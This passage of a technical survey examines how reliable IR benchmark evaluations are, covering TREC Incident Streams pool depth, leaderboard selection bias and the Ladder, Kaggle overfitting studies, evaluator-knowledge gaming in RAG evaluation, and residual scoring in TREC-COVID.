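### Shallow and deep judging on 13 events

To isolate the effect of depth, Buntain and colleagues looked only at the 13 events with enough judgments from both the shallow and the deep pools. These included three wildfires, three tornado outbreaks, a flood, a school shooting, a windstorm and several explosions or gas leaks. They used only the best run that each of the five teams had submitted before July, because several similar runs from one team would have distorted the comparison.

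F1 for information types, averaged over the five runs, was lower with the deep pools on all 13 events. In some cases, such as a tornado outbreak in April 2020, the difference was larger than the margin of error. By type, F1 was higher with the deep pools for only seven of the 25, including weather reports, news reports and first-hand observations. Despite the lower scores, the order of the runs hardly changed:

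| Measure | Pearson correlation of the scores | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, top 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Type F1, actionable | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Type F1, all | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Type accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Priority F1, actionable | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Priority F1, all | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Priority correlation, actionable | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Priority correlation, all | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Scores usually fall when deeper pools bring in harder tweets. Because every team's scores fell, Buntain and colleagues think the cause lies in the task and the events, not in any one system. They suggest that the tweets added by deeper pooling may also be more specific to a single crisis, and that systems trained on many different crises may label them poorly. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. A test would need to check whether those tweets are more specific to their event, and whether scores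 fall less for systems trained on the same kind of disaster.

### What five runs can show

With five runs, rho changes in steps of 0.1, so a value of 0.90 means that exactly one pair of neighbouring runs swapped places. The description of the priority measures as "less stable" is therefore based on one swap on each of two measures. Across all eight measures, 78 of the 80 pairwise comparisons between runs kept the same order.

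The unchanged order is good evidence that the rankings were not random, since two unrelated rankings of five runs match exactly only once in 120 times, though hardly anyone would have expected deeper judging to scramble the order completely. Participants want to know how often two runs swap places, and five runs give only ten pairs to estimate this from. If the pairs were independent, finding no swaps among ten would still be consistent with a true swap rate of up to 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Pairs that share a run are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Using eight measures adds little information because they all score the same five runs.

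The teams were also far apart on some measures. In *Siena's Incident Stream System SISS*, Liu, Small and colleagues report an nDCG of 0.4285 for Siena College's only run in 2021-A. The best runs from Dublin and from the University of La Rochelle in France scored 0.6115 and 0.6050. On priority F1 for actionable types, Siena scored 0.0864, less than half of La Rochelle's best score. Deeper judging would have had to change these scores drastically to put Siena ahead. The gaps were smaller on type F1 over all types, where the best scores of Dublin, Siena and La Rochelle were 0.3211, 0.3108 and 0.2901, so perfect agreement on that measure is somewhat more informative.

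All five runs came from teams whose systems had helped to build the pool. Buntain and colleagues conclude that the stable ranking suggests the pools are complete enough to evaluate systems, but add that reusability needs more research. The comparison supports their conclusion for the five teams that took part. It can't show how a team that had not contributed to the pool would rank, because nobody ran a leave-out test.

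### University College Dublin's nine runs

Comparing similar runs is a harder test of whether the order holds. Wang and Lillis published scores for nine runs under the 2021-A judgments, the 2021-B judgments and both together. The ranks and tau values in this section are calculated from those scores and do not appear in their paper.

Most of the nine runs were variants of one design, a pretrained language model that the team fine-tuned to predict types and priority together. Run1 used a smaller version of the model and run3 a larger one. The ensembles combined several models, giving each tweet every type and the highest priority that any of them predicted. Other runs used extra training tweets, made by altering existing tweets or generated by another language model. The simplest run, strans.nb, used a basic classifier and derived a tweet's priority from its types.

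The table shows nDCG over the top 100 tweets, with each run's rank among the nine in brackets:

| Run | Submitted | 2021-A | 2021-B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run1 | May | 0.6115 (1) | 0.4499 (4) | 0.4727 (1) |
| run3 | May | 0.6051 (2) | 0.4583 (1) | 0.4707 (2) |
| mtl.ens.new | October | 0.5951 (3) | 0.4555 (2) | 0.4643 (3) |
| mtl.ens (run4) | May, corrected in June | 0.5907 (4) | 0.4521 (3) | 0.4617 (5) |
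| mtl.fta | October | 0.5890 (5) | 0.4464 (5) | 0.4630 (4) |
| run2 | May | 0.5848 (6) | 0.4361 (7) | 0.4569 (6) |
| mtl.ens.fta | October | 0.5755 (7) | 0.4448 (6) | 0.4515 (7) |
| mtl.fta.nla | October | 0.5290 (8) | 0.4069 (8) | 0.4193 (8) |
| strans.nb | October | 0.4297 (9) | 0.3380 (9) | 0.3368 (9) |
| Best run of any team | | 0.6115 | 0.4791 | 0.4904 |

Dublin's Run1 had the best nDCG of all submissions under the 2021-A judgments. In 2021-B it ranked fourth among Dublin's runs, and another team's run ranked first overall. Four of the 36 pairs of Dublin runs changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.78.

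The top scores were very close. In 2021-A, run1 led run3 by only 0.0064 over seven events. Even if the difference between the two runs had a standard deviation of only 0.02 across events, the standard error of that lead would be 0.008, so the result gave no good reason to prefer run1. In 2021-B, the first four Dublin runs were within 0.0084 of one another.

The ranking changes less in the column for both sets of judgments. Run1 is first among the nine again, and only one pair is in a different order from 2021-A (tau 0.94). The 2021-B judgments can't simply be the 2021-A judgments with more added, because the last two columns would then be identical. The tau of 0.78 therefore compares rankings from two sets of labels that are at least partly separate. The 0.94 is more relevant to a benchmark that keeps its old judgments and adds to them.

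The other measures were mostly less stable than nDCG:

| Measure | Tau, 2021-A and 2021-B | Tau, 2021-A and both |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, top 100 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Type F1, actionable | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Type F1, all | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Type accuracy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Priority F1, actionable | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Priority F1, all | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Priority correlation, actionable | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Priority correlation, all | 0.44 | 0.78 |

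As in the organisers' comparison, the priority measures moved more than the type measures. But 46 of the 288 comparisons (16 percent) changed order between 2021-A and 2021-B, against only 2 of 80 (2.5 percent) in the organisers' comparison. The Dublin runs were more alike, and the set of events changed as well as the depth. Readers can't separate the effect of depth from that of the new events using the published tables, but the organisers could by rescoring the runs, since every run labelled every event.

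Accuracy was the steadiest measure and the only one on which all nine runs scored higher in 2021-B. A system gains accuracy for each type it correctly leaves off a tweet, and most tweets have only a few of the 25 types. Accuracy can therefore rise while a system gets worse at finding the types that apply. Run3's accuracy rose from 0.8852 to 0.8964, while its F1 over all types fell from 0.3100 to 0.2539.

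The choice of judgments also affected what the team could learn from its experiments. Run2 was the same as run1 except that its training data included altered copies of tweets. It did worse than run1 on all four priority measures under the 2021-A judgments, better on three of them under the 2021-B judgments, and worse on all four under both sets together. Wang and Lillis conclude that it is hard to say whether the technique helped.

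### The lead on priority correlation

Dublin lost the lead on nDCG but gained it on priority correlation for actionable types. In 2021-A, two La Rochelle runs were first with 0.4349, and Dublin's best run, the ensemble mtl.ens, had 0.3250. In 2021-B, mtl.ens led the field with 0.2302. Unless the La Rochelle runs were missing from that field, their correlation fell by at least 0.20. With both sets of judgments, a run from outside Dublin was first again, with 0.3072 against Dublin's best of 0.2886. Actionable tweets are rare at both pool depths, so this correlation depends on relatively few tweets per event, which may be why it changed so much.

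Wang and Lillis label this measure "Pri R" and describe it as recall. Buntain and colleagues and Boros and colleagues define it as a Pearson correlation, which must be right, because one La Rochelle run scored −0.0177 and recall can't be negative. La Rochelle's 0.4349 therefore means that its priority scores correlated only moderately with the assessors', not that it found 43 percent of some set of tweets.

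The Dublin figures warrant some caution for two reasons. First, NIST describes the June submission of the ensemble as run4 with an alignment fault corrected, but Wang and Lillis give the two versions a single row, so the scores in that row may come from different versions. Without the ensemble, run1 would still fall from first to third among the remaining eight. Second, Buntain and colleagues write that run3 had the best score on the most measures in 2021-A, but it is not first on any measure in the Dublin table. The two papers may have used different versions of the runs or different sets of submissions.

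Some broader findings held up. Dublin and La Rochelle had the strongest systems overall, and each trained one model to predict types and priority together. The New Jersey Institute of Technology treated them as separate tasks and did about as well on types but worse on priority. Buntain and colleagues think joint training explains the difference, although the teams' systems also differed in other ways.

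### Why so many tweets were critical

The mix of information types was similar at both depths. The seven most common types in the shallow pools were also the seven most common in the deep pools, and the same was true of the seven rarest. Priority was different. Among relevant tweets, the assessors gave these labels:

| Priority | Shallow pools, 2021-A | Deep pools, 2021-B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.7% | 37.8% |
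| Medium | 29.9% | 29.1% |
| High | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Critical | 12.9% | 8.8% |

The organisers had built the pools partly from the systems' priority scores, so if those scores were any good, urgent tweets should become rarer deeper in the pools. Buntain and colleagues nevertheless call the fall in urgent tweets surprising. The difference from earlier years is harder to explain. In those years, about 15 percent of tweets had been high or critical (only about 1 percent were critical), compared with 41 percent in the shallow pools and 33 percent in the deep ones.

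A change in the share of critical tweets can change F1 even if a system works as well as before. Suppose a classifier catches half of the critical tweets and wrongly marks 10 percent of the others as critical. Its F1 for that level is 0.46 when 12.9 percent of tweets are critical, but 0.39 when 8.8 percent are, because it correctly marks fewer tweets as critical and wrongly marks slightly more. This could explain part of the fall in priority scores between the two editions.

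Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from earlier years. The first is that in 2021 the organisers collected tweets about past disasters through Twitter's commercial archive, and urgent tweets may be more likely than others to stay on the platform long after a crisis. The second is that the assessors may have become quicker to call a tweet critical. The organisers had updated the training material and, in 2021-A only, also asked assessors about each tweet's author and intended audience, which may have affected how they judged its priority.

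The researchers lean towards the change in the data as the explanation for the rise in critical tweets. Many of the assessors had worked on earlier editions, and even after 2021-B dropped the extra questions, critical tweets were still far more common than in those editions. The critical share did fall by almost a third without the questions, so they may have contributed. But they are unlikely to have had a large effect, since they produced author and audience labels for only about 1,100 tweets each. Pooling by priority may also have raised the share of urgent tweets, but the track had already started pooling in 2020.

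The shallow and deep pools differed in the questions put to the assessors as well as in depth. Each tweet had only one assessor, so there is no measure of how consistently the assessors used the priority levels. The organisers could have mixed a few hundred of the 2021-A tweets into the autumn blocks to see whether assessors still gave them the same priority.

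## How far to trust an early public leaderboard

An early leaderboard on a pooled test set can show that a run is broken or far behind the others. It usually can't order runs that are a few hundredths apart, and the score at the top is probably too high. Some of the uncertainty comes from having few events and a judged set built from earlier runs. Leaderboards add more error because teams can submit repeatedly and someone then picks the best of several runs.

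### What early feedback is good for

Wang and Lillis write that quick feedback from the Incident Streams leaderboard led them to explore a wide range of approaches. Their results include two cases where a few events were informative. One was the basic classifier strans.nb, which ranked last of the nine Dublin runs on nDCG, far behind the others, under both the 2021-A and 2021-B judgments.

The other case, the ensemble mtl.ens.fta, looks like a fault. It combined three models that scored between 0.201 and 0.239 on their own in F1 for actionable types in 2021-A, but it scored only 0.159. Its accuracy was also the lowest of the nine, which suggests it gave tweets too many types. Under the 2021-B judgments, its F1 fell to 0.095. A team that sees such a score early can look for the cause before the final evaluation.

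Seven disaster events are too few to reliably rank runs whose scores are close. Keeping the leaderboard open for longer doesn't help, because every new run is scored on the same seven events. A run that happens to do well on them keeps its advantage until the organisers add others.

Pool bias can also get worse over time, because the judged set stays fixed while the systems change. A search leaderboard can therefore show no progress just when systems start to find relevant documents that earlier systems missed.

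### The best of nine runs

Suppose a team has nine equally good runs, and each run's score has an independent random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the team reports the run with the highest score, that score is very likely to be too high. It would be too low only if all nine errors were negative, and the chance of that is 1 in 512.

For *n* runs with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score exceeds the true value on average by

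$$E\left[\max_i \varepsilon_i\right]=c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For nine runs $c_n$ is 1.485, so the best run looks about 0.03 too good.

| Number of runs | $c_n$ | Average overstatement if $\sigma$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 |

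Most of the effect comes from the first few runs, so a leaderboard can be misleading even without hundreds of entries per team. The effect also favours teams that submit more runs. NIST's *Participants* lists one run for Siena, six for La Rochelle and ten for Dublin in 2021. If all these runs had been equally good, with independent errors of 0.02, La Rochelle's best score would on average have been 0.025 above Siena's, and Dublin's 0.031 above.

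In practice, the errors of one team's runs are rarely independent. Most of Dublin's runs used the same family of language model and faced the same events, so an unusual event would have raised or lowered many of their scores together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, each error consists of a part that all the runs share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all nine scores equally and can't help one run to beat another. Only the other part matters for the choice, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The overstatement becomes

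$$c_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The figure for nine runs falls from 0.030 to 0.013 with a correlation of 0.8, and to 0.007 with a correlation of 0.95. Even 0.007 is slightly more than run1's lead of 0.0064 over run3 in 2021-A, which the 2021-B judgments reversed.

Correlations this strong are plausible. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied a photo quality prediction contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. They repeatedly split the test data in two and found that the scores of the top 50 submissions tended to rise and fall together from split to split. They concluded that these submissions used related classifiers that failed on roughly the same photos.

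But the score still includes the error that all nine runs share. If the seven events happen to suit Dublin's design, all nine may score 0.02 too high, and choosing among them does not change that.

Choosing the highest-scoring run still makes sense when the runs differ in true quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, and the scores have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of nine runs then scores about 0.042 above the average run. About half of that lead is real and half is luck, so the team gains about 0.02 in quality by choosing this run but should expect its score to fall by about 0.02 on new events.

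### Early and late entries in Incident Streams

The Incident Streams organisers used early scores to choose the entries for their official results. In their announcement of 2021-B, Cody Buntain, Richard McCreadie and Ian Soboroff (2021) said they would take each team's highest-performing system from the leaderboard or from 2021-A.

Rescoring the chosen runs in 2021-B removed part of the selection effect, since 12 of the 26 events were new. But the 14 older events stayed in the test set. If a team chose its best run on seven of them and overstated its score there by 0.03, the average over 26 events would still be too high by 0.03 × 7/26, or about 0.008. (This assumes that deeper judging leaves the error on the old events unchanged.)

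The announcement didn't say which measure decided the "highest-performing" system. In the Dublin team's scores under the 2021-A judgments, five of the nine runs were best of the nine on at least one of the eight measures. A rule like this should name the measure in advance, because choosing it afterwards gives another chance to pick a lucky score.

A more serious problem is that the organisers released some of the labels over the summer to support the leaderboard. In a note to their results for all the 2021 data, Buntain and colleagues say this put systems submitted earlier at a disadvantage. An ensemble submitted on 18 October, the last possible day, led on the most measures in those results.

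Teams that submitted in May had no labels for the disasters whose tweets they had to classify, but a team that submitted in October could have trained on some of the tweets that counted in the final evaluation. That training would also have helped with other tweets from the same disasters, because it would have included labelled examples with the local place names and hashtags. This advantage doesn't carry over to the next disaster, for which no labels exist yet.

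The effect could have been large compared with the gaps between runs. If training on released labels raised F1 by 0.10 on seven of the 26 events and left the others unchanged, average F1 would rise by 0.027, about three times the nDCG gap between the first and fourth Dublin runs in 2021-B.

The published scores don't show how much late entries gained from the 2021-A labels. A run trained on those labels should do unusually well when scored against them, yet run1, from May, had the best nDCG of all submissions under the 2021-A judgments, including those from October. This suggests that the late systems either made little use of the labels or gained little from them in ranking tweets by priority. They may still have gained on the other measures.

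The division into early and late runs is also imprecise. NIST dates one of the New Jersey team's runs to 27 June, almost four weeks after the organisers had planned to return the 2021-A scores. It still counted as early in the comparison of shallow and deep pools, which used runs submitted before July. A fairer comparison would use only the 12 events that assessors first judged for 2021-B. The organisers already had every run's output for those events, and if the assessors had not yet made the labels, no team could have trained on them before the deadline.

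### Repeated submission and the Ladder

A team can learn something about the hidden labels from its leaderboard score. If the team keeps the changes that raise its score and drops the rest, its system gradually adapts to that test set. Blum and Hardt describe an extreme case, an attack that raises the score without any knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote.

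Each kept submission matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After *k* submissions on *n* labels, the apparent gain is on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions on 4,000 labels give an apparent accuracy of about 61 percent, although the combined submission would still be right only half the time on new data.

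Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organisers choose a margin $\eta$, such as 0.01.
2. They compute the error rate of each new submission on the hidden labels but do not publish it yet.
3. If this error is lower than the published best by more than $\eta$, they round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
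4. Otherwise they show the old best again.

With a margin of 0.01, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured error | Published error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.274 | 0.27 |

The team never learns that its second submission was slightly better than its first, or that its fourth was slightly worse than its third. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so the published score can change only about 100 times, however often the team submits. This limits how much the team can learn about the hidden labels.

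The guarantee concerns the best submission so far. Let $R_t$ be the published error after submission *t*, and $R_D(f_i)$ the error that submission *i* would have on unlimited new data. With a suitable margin, it holds with high probability for *k* submissions and *n* labelled examples that

$$\max_{t\le k}\left|\min_{i\le t}R_D(f_i)-R_t\right|\le O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

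The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound grows very slowly as teams keep submitting. But the bound is loose. For 4,000 examples, its exact form guarantees with 95 percent probability only that the published error is within about 0.20 of the true best after 100 submissions, and within 0.22 after 1,000. Blum and Hardt also prove that, for $k$ submissions and $n$ examples, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

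The Ladder did much better in experiments than its bound guarantees. The experiments used a version without a fixed margin, which publishes a new score if it improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference. Under the random-label attack with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's published scores were only slightly biased, while those of Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased. Replaying 1,785 real submissions from the photo competition hardly changed the top ten. On 8,400 separate labels not used for the public ranking, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the top one after correction for multiple comparisons.

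The Ladder cannot correct for missing judgments, because it assumes that the hidden examples are a random, fully labelled sample of the data of interest. It protects against overfitting to that sample, but if the labels give a wrong error rate, the Ladder publishes the wrong rate. Suppose a search team's published error is 0.30. Its new system has a true error of 0.26 but returns relevant documents that no one has judged. Counting those documents as wrong adds 0.05, so the measured error is 0.31. The leaderboard still shows 0.30, and the team gets no sign that its system has improved.

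It doesn't help much with a small number of events either. If each of seven disasters counts as one independent example, the formula gives a probability of failure above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The Incident Streams leaderboard was probably less at risk from repeated submission anyway. Teams submitted through GitHub, the organisers ran the scoring, and five teams entered only 33 runs in the whole year.

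### Large leaderboards that held up

Two large studies suggest that public leaderboards can be quite reliable. In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) examined the leaderboards of a large set of search benchmarks. They used a bootstrap, which imitates a new sample of queries by drawing from the existing ones with replacement. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew as many queries as the leaderboard had (5,793 in the document task) and reranked the runs.

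The top run never fell below third place in either task. In document search it came first in 91.2 percent of trials, second in 7.4 percent and third in 1.4 percent. In passage search it came first in 72.7 percent. Lower places were less certain, and the fifth-ranked document run finished fifth in only 22.9 percent of trials, although a baseline in 38th place stayed there in every trial.

Craswell and colleagues also had results for 45 queries that did not count towards the public document leaderboard. On these, the top public run ranked fourth on average over the bootstrap trials by mean reciprocal rank and third by nDCG@10. With the more complete TREC labels for the same queries, it ranked fifth and sixth respectively. Several other runs did better on average, but the top public run still finished well ahead of the baseline.

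They doubt that the top run reached first place by overfitting, because its institution had submitted only two runs, while the three most active institutions had submitted 12, 11 and 7. The rules allowed each group at most two submissions a month. They suggest that some other runs did better with the TREC labels because their teams may have trained on the previous year's TREC labels. The selection effect could also explain part of the fall, since the leader was the best of about forty runs on the public queries. Teams can also overfit collectively, by sharing code and building on whatever did well on the leaderboard.

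The bootstrap result doesn't apply to a test with seven disasters. If results vary as much between disasters as between queries, the standard error is about 29 times larger with seven disasters than with 5,793 queries. The bootstrap also doesn't test for pool bias. MS MARCO has only about one known relevant result per query, and every trial reuses the same labels. A run that loses credit for unlabelled results therefore loses it in all 1,000 trials, which makes its low rank look stable.

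The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), examined repeated submission in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle typically shuffles its test examples and divides them into a public part, which determines the leaderboard, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. If teams were overfitting to the public part, their public scores would rise while their private scores stopped improving.

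Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting to public leaderboards. Among the highest-scoring submissions, any overfitting was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. One speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions, and the public part of its test set had only 3,171 examples, yet progress on that part still carried over to the private part.

These Kaggle competitions had labels for every test example, and the private part was usually a random sample from the same data as the public part. In Incident Streams, the final evaluation added different disasters and harder tweets. The Kaggle results show that repeated submission alone rarely does much harm, but they do not cover errors from missing judgments or from a small set of events.

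One of the exceptions, a contest on decoding brain recordings, is more like a disaster benchmark. Its test set had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, and the organisers put all of each person's examples in either the public or the private part. Public and private scores differed much more than usual. Thousands of tweets from seven disasters may likewise amount to a much smaller test than their number suggests.

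Roelofs and colleagues also chose to study scores rather than ranks. They point out that when many submissions have similar scores, random noise can reorder them even if no one has overfitted. So their finding that scores held up doesn't mean the leaderboard order was stable too.

### When systems know the reference answers

A team can also raise its score by finding out, or guessing, what the evaluation will reward. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much systems can gain this way. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and then writes an answer that cites them. The test had 19 report requests. For each, human assessors had written about 10 to 20 reference facts, called nuggets, as questions with accepted answers.

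The evaluation used a language model to check whether each sentence of a report answered any of the nugget questions and whether the cited document supported that sentence. Nugget recall is the share of the reference facts that the report covers.

The researchers built a system called Crucible that works in a similar way. It reads the retrieved documents, writes its own list of nuggets, looks for sentences that answer them and assembles these into a report. They then gave it different kinds of inside knowledge:

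| What Crucible knew | Effect on its scores |
|---|---|
| The prompt for checking citations | Citation support rose by 18 to 20 percent |
| The reference nuggets | Nugget recall rose by 44 to 59 percent |
| The nuggets and the evaluation's prompts | All measures reached 0.97 to 0.99 |

With access to the prompts, Crucible could run the evaluation's own checks on its sentences and discard those that failed. With the nuggets, it could also search directly for the facts that would count. Combining the two produced the near-perfect scores, which Dietz and colleagues say do not represent real achievements. They compared two reports for one request themselves, one from the ordinary version and one from the version with full inside knowledge, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts.

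Giving a system the exact nuggets is an extreme case, but a system can come close to it without a leak. Crucible independently generated some of the human assessors' questions, including one about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a plaintiff. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when a language model generates the reference facts and people only filter them, because a system built on a similar model may generate the same ones.

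Some of the gains may be real. One researcher found the citations more faithful after the filtering, and a system that removes unsupported claims is better for its users, but an automatic score can't show how much better. In a later test at TREC 2025, filtering raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered systems all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a different task, where people checked the citations, the team's systems scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the scores based on human judgments varied much more between systems.

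Dietz and colleagues recommend evaluation platforms that hide the reference facts and prompts but still let researchers test new systems. The same precaution applies to a pooled leaderboard. Organisers who want to give teams training labels can release all the labels for one set of events and keep all the labels for the other events private until submissions close.

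## Comparing results from different rounds

University College Dublin's run1 had an nDCG of 0.61 under the first set of 2021 Incident Streams judgments and 0.45 under the second, although its output was the same both times. So a system that scores 0.45 in one round and 0.60 in the next may not have improved. Measuring progress requires scoring old and new systems on the same events with the same judgments, or finding a good substitute.

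### What changes between rounds

New events, deeper pools, different contributing systems and different assessors can all move the score of an unchanged system. For example, a run's precision at 20 is 0.45 if a strict assessor judges 9 of its top 20 tweets relevant, and 0.60 if a lenient one judges 12 relevant.

TREC-COVID drew on three groups of assessors: 17 professional indexers from the US National Library of Medicine, ten medical students, and 40 other people with medical or biomedical training. Roberts and colleagues write that the students worked mainly in the first few rounds and the 40 others mainly in the later ones. The organisers tried to keep each topic with the same assessor but could not always do so. The organisers did not have two people judge the same papers, so the effect of changing assessors on scores is unknown.

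An assessor's standards can also shift over time. Some TREC-COVID assessors told the organisers that they might have judged earlier papers differently given what they had since learned about the disease. Voorhees and colleagues say the organisers did not ask assessors to revise such judgments. Instructions can change too, as they did between the two Incident Streams editions of 2021.

Comparing each year's best system with that year's baseline doesn't solve the problem. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track*, report how far the best run using a pretrained language model was ahead of the best traditional run on nDCG@10:

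| Task | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | 29% | 23% | 15% |
| Passage search | 38% | 42% | 36% |

Craswell and colleagues warn that comparing these percentages across years is "not very meaningful" because the data differed. In 2021 the organisers switched to much larger collections, while the judging budget hardly changed. The first row is therefore weak evidence that traditional systems were catching up.

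### Residual scoring in TREC-COVID

TREC-COVID had a further complication, because the organisers published the judgments after each round and kept the old topics. Teams could then look for papers similar to those judged relevant, a technique known as relevance feedback. Without a safeguard, they could also have put the papers already judged relevant at the top of their runs. On a topic with 20 such papers, a run would have had perfect precision at 20 without finding anything new.

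The organisers prevented this with residual scoring, which works as follows:

1. For each topic, teams leave out every paper that an assessor judged in an earlier round, whether relevant or not.
2. The organisers delete any such papers that remain in a run, and the papers below them move up.
3. Assessors judge new papers, and the organisers score the runs with the new judgments only.

The rule applied to all runs, including those that had not used the old judgments, so every system was looking for the same remaining papers.

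Residual scoring tends to lower the scores of an unchanged system, because assessors judge the papers at the top of the list first and those are the likeliest to be relevant. Suppose a system ranks ten papers like this:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

A system's precision at 5 is 0.80 in the first round. If assessors judge exactly its top five papers, the next round starts at rank 6 of the system's list, and its precision at 5 is 0.40.

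Voorhees and colleagues predicted after the first round that scores would appear to fall for this reason. In fact, the best scores rose in every round:

| Round | Topics | Runs | Judgments so far | Best automatic run | Best feedback run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 143 | 8,691 | 0.608 | none |
| 2 | 35 | 136 | 20,728 | 0.625 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 40 | 79 | 33,068 | 0.687 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 45 | 72 | 46,203 | 0.722 | 0.784 |
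| 5 | 50 | 126 | 69,318 | 0.754 | 0.850 |

Automatic runs used no human help and no earlier judgments on the topics, while feedback runs used earlier judgments. Scores are nDCG@10 for the first three rounds and nDCG@20 for the last two.

Several things could have outweighed the expected fall. Teams had more judgments to learn from in each new round. The collection more than doubled between the second and third rounds, from 59,851 to 128,492 articles, which added relevant papers that nobody had judged. The final round also had far more judging than the first. The median system generally improved too, but Roberts and colleagues note that this could be because weaker teams dropped out.

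One team's results suggest that readers can learn little about any single method from the rise in the best scores. Sabir's best automatic run had a precision at 5 of 0.78 in the first round, and a run with a similar name had 0.69 in the third. The two runs had almost the same nDCG@10, at 0.608 and 0.603. If they used much the same method, its scores held steady or fell while the best score in the field rose by 0.17.

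Comparisons within a round are safer because its runs had the same topics, papers and judgments. In the second round, two of the ten best runs by nDCG, excluding those with human involvement, were automatic. In the fifth, the best automatic run came 33rd. This is good evidence that feedback runs had come to outperform the others.

### Why each judgment file names two rounds

Assessors kept working while teams prepared their next runs, so the organisers numbered the sets of judgments in half-rounds. Sets 1 and 1.5 both came from first-round runs. Set 1 was ready before the second round began, and assessors made set 1.5 while teams worked on their second-round runs. The organisers kept set 1.5 private until the second round was over, then used it with set 2 to score that round.

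The papers in the collection also changed between rounds. Roberts and colleagues report that about 7,000 articles disappeared between the second and third rounds, and that assessors had already judged about 600 of them. Roughly 2,000 of the 7,000 had only received a new identifier, which can happen when a journal publishes a preprint. Other papers kept their identifier but had new content, and assessors judged changed papers again. Between the first two rounds, for example, 284 papers gained a missing abstract or full text.

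A judgment file therefore has to match both the collection and the round. If it still listed a deleted paper as relevant, every run would lose recall for failing to find a paper that was no longer there. In NIST's naming system, `qrels-covid_d5_j4.5-5` is a file of relevance judgments ("qrels" in TREC's terminology) for the version of the collection used in round 5 ("d5"), and it contains judgment sets 4.5 and 5 ("j4.5-5"). The organisers scored the fifth round with this file. `qrels-covid_d5_j0.5-5` contains all the judgments.

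Two files can cover the same judgment sets and still contain different numbers of judgments, because some papers are missing from one version of the collection. In the fourth round, teams did not know when they submitted that some papers' identifiers had changed. Almost every run therefore contained already judged papers under new identifiers, which the organisers had to remove before scoring.

The organisers never scored the submitted runs with the complete file. The archived runs from later rounds also lack the papers that residual scoring removed, so rescoring those runs with the complete file would count many known relevant papers as not found. To compare systems on the complete file, researchers have to run the systems again.

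Roberts and colleagues define four ways to use the finished collection, so a score labelled only "TREC-COVID" could come from any of them. Researchers can test on the final collection with all the judgments, or on each round's collection with the judgments up to that point. They can also train on earlier topics and test on new ones, or train on earlier judgments and test on the remaining papers for the same topics.

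### Scoring old and new systems together

The simplest fair way to compare rounds is to rescore stored runs on the combined judgments. The Incident Streams organisers did this for all their 2021 data, since every run included labels for every event. This requires no new work from the teams, but it can't remove any advantage that later systems gained from released labels.

If the stored runs don't cover the new events, someone has to run the old systems again. The organisers of the We Want Web task at NTCIR, a Japanese series of search evaluations, asked a team that had done well in one round to run the same system on the next round's topics. They call the result a revived run. The same assessors then judged the old and new systems on the same topics, so a difference in their scores was evidence of progress.

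A revived run is informative only if the team has kept the system unchanged, including its models and settings. It should also contribute to the new pool, so that pool bias doesn't lower its score.

Running a standard baseline in each round takes less work. From the second round of TREC-COVID, the University of Waterloo supplied runs made with Anserini, an open-source search toolkit, as "a common yardstick between rounds". Readers can then compare a new system with a known method, but the size of the new system's lead still depends on the topics and documents, as the deep learning track's percentages show.

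NIST planned comparisons between years in advance for TRECVID, its evaluation of video search. From 2019 to 2021, teams in the ad hoc search task submitted results each year for the same 20 "progress" queries, along with that year's new ones. The organisers delayed judging the progress queries. In 2020 they had ten of them judged to compare systems from 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 they used the other ten to compare systems from all three years.

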